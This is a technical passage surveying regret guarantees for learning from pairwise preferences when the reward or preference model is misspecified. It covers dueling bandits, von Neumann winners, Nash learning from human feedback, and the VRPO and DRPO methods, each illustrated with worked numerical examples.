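Both results can be applied to a restricted reward class by treating its closest member as the ideal reward and the annotators as faulty. Suppose the closest member is within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$, up to a constant added for each prompt. The annotators' choice probabilities then differ from the ideal ones by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so $\omega\le\varepsilon T/2$. An adversary could also reproduce their choices by flipping at most about $\varepsilon T/2$ labels. Measuring regret by $r^*$ instead of the closest member adds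 only a few multiples of $\varepsilon$ per round.

The dimension now enters as $d\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Zhang and colleagues note that applying a bound for corrupted numerical rewards to misspecification introduces the same extra factor of $\sqrt d$. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is 0.01, while the corresponding term from Di and colleagues is about 0.25 per round, before constants, for reward gaps of at most 1.

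The method that Foster and colleagues build on can handle one kind of comparison directly. Suppose each prompt comes with a reference response and $K$ candidates. The learner picks a candidate, and an annotator says whether it beats the reference. If a win counts as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0, the reward class consists of predicted win probabilities. The closest member of the class is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true probabilities, so the learner loses win probability of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K$ per round. This result is useful with four candidates but not with thousands.

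A direct preference version of the $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ result would let the learner choose both responses from a large set. The lower bound extends easily to this version. If the hidden response has reward $7.5\varepsilon$ and all others have reward 0, annotators split evenly on every pair that doesn't include it, so those comparisons don't help the learner find it.

A matching algorithm would need to choose pairs whose feature differences cover every direction in which the remaining responses differ. Its proof would have to bound the effect of misspecification on a maximum likelihood fit, preferably without multiplying $\varepsilon$ by $\kappa$. To adapt to an unknown $\varepsilon$ as Foster and colleagues do, the algorithm would also need to give all the learners the same opponent, because rewards for beating different opponents aren't on the same scale.

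## Competing with the best policy without a correct reward model

The guarantees for nearly linear bandits all weaken as $\varepsilon$ grows. Under an agnostic guarantee, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in a fixed class, whatever process generates the preferences. This guarantee contains no $\varepsilon$ because it doesn't compare the learner with the true optimum, but it is weak if the class contains no good policy.

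Suppose again that answers with 0, 1 and 2 worked examples have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. A linear score on the number of examples leads to a policy that always uses either the most examples or the fewest. If these two policies make up the class, the better one uses two examples. A learner that copies it has no agnostic regret, but each of its answers earns 1 less reward than the answer with one example, which annotators would prefer 73% of the time. More data won't change this, because no policy in the class does better.

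The guarantee still rules out the worse failure in which a reward fitted only to comparisons of one-example answers with two-example answers led to answers with no examples. An agnostic learner that chooses its own comparisons can't settle on the policy of giving no examples, because the other policy in the class beats it 73% of the time.

### A randomised winner

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea for dueling bandits in which each round brings a new context, such as a prompt, and the learner picks two of $K$ actions for a duel. The paper uses a class $\Pi$ of policies, each of which picks an action for every context, but assumes neither a reward function nor transitive preferences.

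The obvious benchmark is a Condorcet winner, a policy that beats every other policy in the class, but one may not exist when preferences form a cycle. Dudík and colleagues sampled from 136 methods of ranking web pages and simulated users' clicks. The chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell rapidly as they included more methods.

Their alternative is the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over policies that wins at least half of its duels against every policy in the class. Suppose policy $a$ beats $b$ in 60% of duels, $b$ beats $c$ in 70%, and $c$ beats $a$ in 90%. Each policy loses to one of the others. But a learner that picks $a$ with probability 0.286, $b$ with 0.571 and $c$ with 0.143 wins exactly half of its duels against each of them.

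Policy $c$ gets the least weight although it has the highest average win rate against the other two, 60%. Choosing by average win rate would select $c$, which loses to $b$ 70% of the time. That rule is also sensitive to duplicates. If the class contains two copies of $b$, the average for $c$ falls to 50% and the average for each copy of $b$ is 53%, so the rule selects a copy of $b$ instead. The von Neumann winner changes only in that the weight on $b$ is split between the copies.

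A von Neumann winner always exists. This follows from a game in which two players each choose a distribution over policies in the class, and the winner of a duel gains a point from the loser. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the first player can guarantee some average score $v$, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more than $v$. Both players have the same options, so swapping their roles leaves the game unchanged, which means $v=-v$ and so $v=0$. A distribution that guarantees a score of zero wins at least half of its duels against any opponent in the class. A policy outside the class may still beat it, as the answer with one example does above.

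### Regret and computing cost

Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and let $P_t(a,b)$ be the expected score of $a$ against $b$ in round $t$. If the learner picks $a_t$ and $b_t$ in context $x_t$, Dudík and colleagues define its regret as

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \frac12\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[P_t(\pi(x_t),a_t)+P_t(\pi(x_t),b_t)\Big].$$

Their first algorithm makes two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, Exp4.P, play against each other. Each copy picks one of the two actions and receives its own score as a reward. Exp4.P guarantees that each copy earns within some amount $R$ of what any policy in the class would have earned against the opponent's actual choices. The two copies' scores always sum to zero, so adding the guarantees shows that the regret is at most $R$, apart from sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is of order

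$$\sqrt{KT\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}.$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. However, Exp4.P stores a weight for every policy, which is impossible when the policy class is large.

The other two algorithms replace this list of weights with a classification oracle, a procedure that finds the policy with the lowest total loss on a given set of contexts. They begin with $m$ rounds of random duels, which they use to estimate how every policy would do against every other. They then compute an approximate von Neumann winner and play it for the remaining rounds. The random duels add at most about $m$ to the regret, and the estimation error adds about $K\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$ in each later round. Choosing $m$ to balance the two gives regret of order $(KT)^{2/3}(\log(|\Pi|/\delta))^{1/3}$.

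The table gives the figures, ignoring constants, for four actions, a million rounds, $\delta=0.05$ and policies that take 1,000 bits to describe.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Exp4.P | 53,000 | $2^{1000}$ weights |
| SparringFPL | 223,000 | 1.1 billion oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | 223,000 | 26 million oracle calls |

Each oracle call has to find the best policy on about 223,000 contexts, which ordinary classifier training only approximates.

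These bounds are of little use for a whole language model. With 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion. With four candidate responses per prompt, even the better bound stays above the trivial limit of $T$ until about 350 billion duels.

### What realizability buys

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, get the better regret rate with a practical amount of computation by assuming that their model is correct. That is, they assume some function in their class $\mathcal F$ correctly predicts the expected score of every action against every other in a given context. The preferences it predicts may contain cycles, so they need not come from a reward function.

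In each round, a regression algorithm predicts a table of scores $\hat Y$. The learner then finds action probabilities $p$ such that every action $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_b \hat Y(i,b)\,p(b)+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p(i)}\le\frac{5K}{\gamma},$$

and draws both actions from $p$. The first term is how well action $i$ should do against the learner. The second is large if the learner rarely tries $i$, so the learner can neglect only actions that it predicts will lose. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how much it explores. For a finite class, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal F|}$, and the extra computation in each round is polynomial in $K$.

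The benchmark is also stricter because it lets the opponent pick the best reply separately in every context instead of following one policy from a class. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee regret sublinear in $T$ against this benchmark, whereas regret against a policy class can always be kept sublinear.

A small violation of realizability increases regret by a limited amount. If some member of $\mathcal F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected scores, the total squared error of the predictions rises by at most $\varepsilon^2$ per round. With $\gamma$ tuned to $\varepsilon$, their proof then gives at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{5K}$ of additional regret per round, which is about 0.22 for four actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

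Saha and Krishnamurthy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret without realizability. They use an example with three actions to show why the usual proofs, which require an accurate estimate of every policy's regret, fail. Action $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$, and $b$ beats $c$ in slightly more than half of their duels. To estimate how far $c$ falls short, the learner must compare it with $b$, but playing $b$ incurs high regret because $a$ always beats it.

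In 2014, Alekh Agarwal and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret for numerical losses, provided that each round's context and losses come independently from one distribution. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) comes within logarithmic factors of that rate when contexts still arrive at random but an adversary chooses the losses in advance. The algorithm adds random noise to the policies' past scores, adjusting the amount to each context and action, and needs an optimisation oracle and extra contexts sampled from the same distribution. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\,\log(2KT)$ for $N$ policies, compared with a $T^{2/3}$ rate for earlier efficient algorithms in this setting. With four actions and policies described by 1,000 bits each, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller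 than the earlier one only after about 2 trillion rounds.

The proof for this algorithm doesn't cover two copies playing each other, because it requires losses that are fixed before play begins. In a duel, each copy's losses depend on the other's choices, which depend on earlier results. The problem therefore remains open for comparisons.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already samples its responses, so a randomised winner is a natural target for training. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats alignment as a contextual dueling bandit problem with the von Neumann winner as the goal. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed a similar goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They replace the reward with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then look for a policy that wins at least half the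 time against any other, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game between two policies.

In practice the game includes a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the first player's payoff as

$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The equilibrium policy has the same form as the usual KL-penalised optimum, except that each response's reward is its win rate against the policy itself.

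The table gives the equilibrium for the earlier cycle, now among three responses that the reference policy produces equally often. The last column shows the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the equilibrium policy.

| $\beta$ | Probability of $a$ | Probability of $b$ | Probability of $c$ | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 55.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 53.6% |
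| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 50.4% |
| No penalty | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 50% |

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarisation experiment in which a policy trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against a policy trained with RLHF from the same model.

Much of the later work is about computing the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy by how much the best opponent can gain against it, including the penalties. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that many algorithms only guarantee that the average of all their policies approaches an equilibrium. Deploying that average would require storing many policies. The paper proves that the final policy converges quickly even without a KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive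 probability. That condition fails whenever one response beats all the others, since the only equilibrium then always produces that response.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the regret of standard iterative methods that collect new comparisons during training can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, because policy updates alone don't explore enough. Their method adds deliberate exploration, which removes this exponential dependence, and needs no separate preference model.

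### A preference model can be misspecified too

Nash learning doesn't assume that a reward exists, but it usually still fits a model from a restricted class. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes fitting a preference model from a parametric class by maximum likelihood, then solving the game for that model. If the class doesn't contain the true preferences, the fitted model is a projection that depends on which pairs annotators compare, as with reward models.

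Bilinear models are one such class, and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies a general version of them. A simple bilinear model predicts that the log-odds of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ are $\phi(a)^\top A\,\phi(b)$, where $A^\top=-A$. This condition makes the sign reverse when the answers are swapped. Suppose an answer's features are a constant 1 and its number of worked examples $n$. Then $A$ has only one free weight $\theta$, and the log-odds are $\theta(n_a-n_b)$, the same as with the linear score from before. If annotators only compare answers with one example to answers with two, the fitted weight is −1, and the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives an answer with no examples. The model predicts that people usually prefer this answer to any answer with examples, but they would prefer an answer with one example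 88% of the time.

Adding $n^2$ as a feature gives the model three free weights, enough to match any win rates among the three answers, including cycles. Determining those weights still requires comparisons of all three pairs.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that early theory for Nash learning assumed the preference model was known or belonged to a finite class. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies the KL penalty partly by noting that a fitted preference model is accurate only near its training data. Munos and colleagues describe a version of Nash learning that updates the policy directly from human choices. This avoids the bias of a fitted model, but people have to be available throughout training to compare any two responses, and the policy class is still restricted.

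### Less noise around the same best fit

Other methods keep a simple reward model and use extra information to limit the damage. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, consider two kinds of misspecification: preferences may not follow from any reward through the assumed formula, or the reward class may be too small. Their method, VRPO, first trains a richer auxiliary preference model. It then fits the simple reward model by minimising the sum of two parts:

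- the usual loss on each recorded choice, minus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on the same pair
- the loss that the auxiliary model expects on new pairs sampled from the reference policy.

If the reference policy is correct, the two auxiliary terms cancel on average, so the loss has the same minimum as before. An accurate auxiliary model makes the loss less sensitive to which pairs happened to be in the data. This reduces the variance of the fitted parameters when the simple model is misspecified, but the reduction vanishes asymptotically if the simple model is correct.

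VRPO reduces the extra noise that misspecification causes. Unlike AuxDPO, it doesn't change what the fit converges to, so it leaves the approximation error unchanged. Ye and colleagues' theorem for VRPO splits the expected regret into a variance term and the regret of the best fit, which is the same with and without VRPO.

Less noise lowers regret only if the expected reward curves downwards around the best fit. Suppose the reference policy uses no examples 6% of the time, one example 47% of the time and two examples 47% of the time. Then 80% of the comparisons between different answers are between one example and two, so the best-fit weight is again −0.31 and the policy uses no examples. With 50 such comparisons, noise makes the fitted weight positive about 12% of the time, and the policy then picks the answer with two examples, which is better. A perfect auxiliary model lowers the variance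 by 29%, which reduces this chance to about 8%, so the average reward falls.

In experiments, VRPO did much better than DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. It won between 78% and 81% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On summaries of Reddit posts, the gain was modest. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a misspecified reference policy, since it was trained only on summaries that people preferred.

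VRPO used a different loss from standard DPO, but DPO with that loss did worse than standard DPO, so the loss doesn't explain the gain. The auxiliary model might, because VRPO also learns from that model's predictions on new responses, which DPO never uses. Training DPO on new pairs labelled by the auxiliary model would show how much of the gain comes from that information rather than from lower variance.

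### Correcting a wrong preference model

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, change the target itself. Their method, DRPO, looks for the policy that most often beats the reference policy. For a recorded pair $y_1,y_2$, let $z$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. DRPO starts with the win rate that a preference model $\hat g$ predicts for the new policy $\pi$ against the recorded responses, and adds the correction

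$$\frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]\big[z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big].$$

The second bracket is the preference model's error on the recorded choice, and the first gives more weight to errors on responses the new policy favours. The idea comes from causal inference. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes the weighted term as a bias correction for the outcome model, which makes the estimate correct on average if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

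For example, suppose that in the worked-examples problem the reference policy produces the three answers equally often, and $\hat g$ comes from the one-feature reward fitted to all three pairs. The table gives the estimated win rate against the reference policy with unlimited data. In the last column, the learner wrongly believes that the reference policy gives the one-example answer half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

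| Policy always uses | True win rate | Preference model alone | DRPO, correct reference | DRPO, wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 examples | 30% | 40% | 30% | 26% |
| 1 example | 70% | 50% | 70% | 64% |
| 2 examples | 50% | 60% | 50% | 47% |

The preference model alone favours answers with two examples. DRPO finds the best answer even though the reward has only one feature. With the wrong reference policy, the weight on answers with one example is a third too small, so DRPO corrects only two thirds of the 20-point error.

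The remaining error is a product of the two components' errors, and the same product appears in Xu and colleagues' guarantee. Let $\Pi$ be the policy class and $v$ a measure of its complexity. The chosen policy's win rate against the reference is below the best in $\Pi$ by at most order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\Big\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big\|\,\big\|\hat g-g^*\big\|,$$

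where $g^*$ is the true preference function and the norms are root-mean-square errors. If the reference policy is known exactly, the last term vanishes and the guarantee is agnostic, since it holds for any preferences and any bounded preference model. It does require that no policy in $\Pi$ produces a response too many times more often than the reference does.

When preferences do follow Bradley-Terry and $\Pi$ contains the best policy, Xu and colleagues also bound the loss in expected reward. The bound for two-stage training contains the full reward error, the bound for DPO contains the full error in the reference policy, and the bound for DRPO contains only the product of these two errors. If the errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.02. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the methods' actual losses come in the same order.

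Beating the reference policy is a weaker goal than beating every policy. In the cycle above, with a uniform reference, DRPO without a KL penalty would choose $c$, which loses to $b$ 70% of the time. If the policy class is restricted, beating the reference can also conflict with maximizing expected reward. A policy whose reward is always 1 higher than the reference's wins 73% of comparisons. One whose reward is 10 higher a fifth of the time and equal otherwise has twice the average advantage but wins only 60%.

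For long responses, the reference probabilities are hard to get right. If each token's probability is off by 1% in the same direction, the probability of a 200-token response is off by a factor of more than seven. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the probability ratios, which limits the variance but brings back some of the preference model's bias.

A test of the estimator used generated film reviews, for which the true win rate was known to be 68.1%. The preference model was replaced with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The error became small if at least one of the two components was correct. When both were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

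GPT-4o judged the trained policies. On summaries, where the reference policy was misspecified, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates between 57.5% and 98.5%. On dialogues, where earlier work suggests that Bradley-Terry fits poorly, it won 57% of comparisons with two-stage training and did about as well as DPO. The 57% win rate is the most direct evidence that the correction helps, because both methods used the same reward model. But the evaluation measured only win rate, which DRPO trains for, while two-stage training maximises reward.
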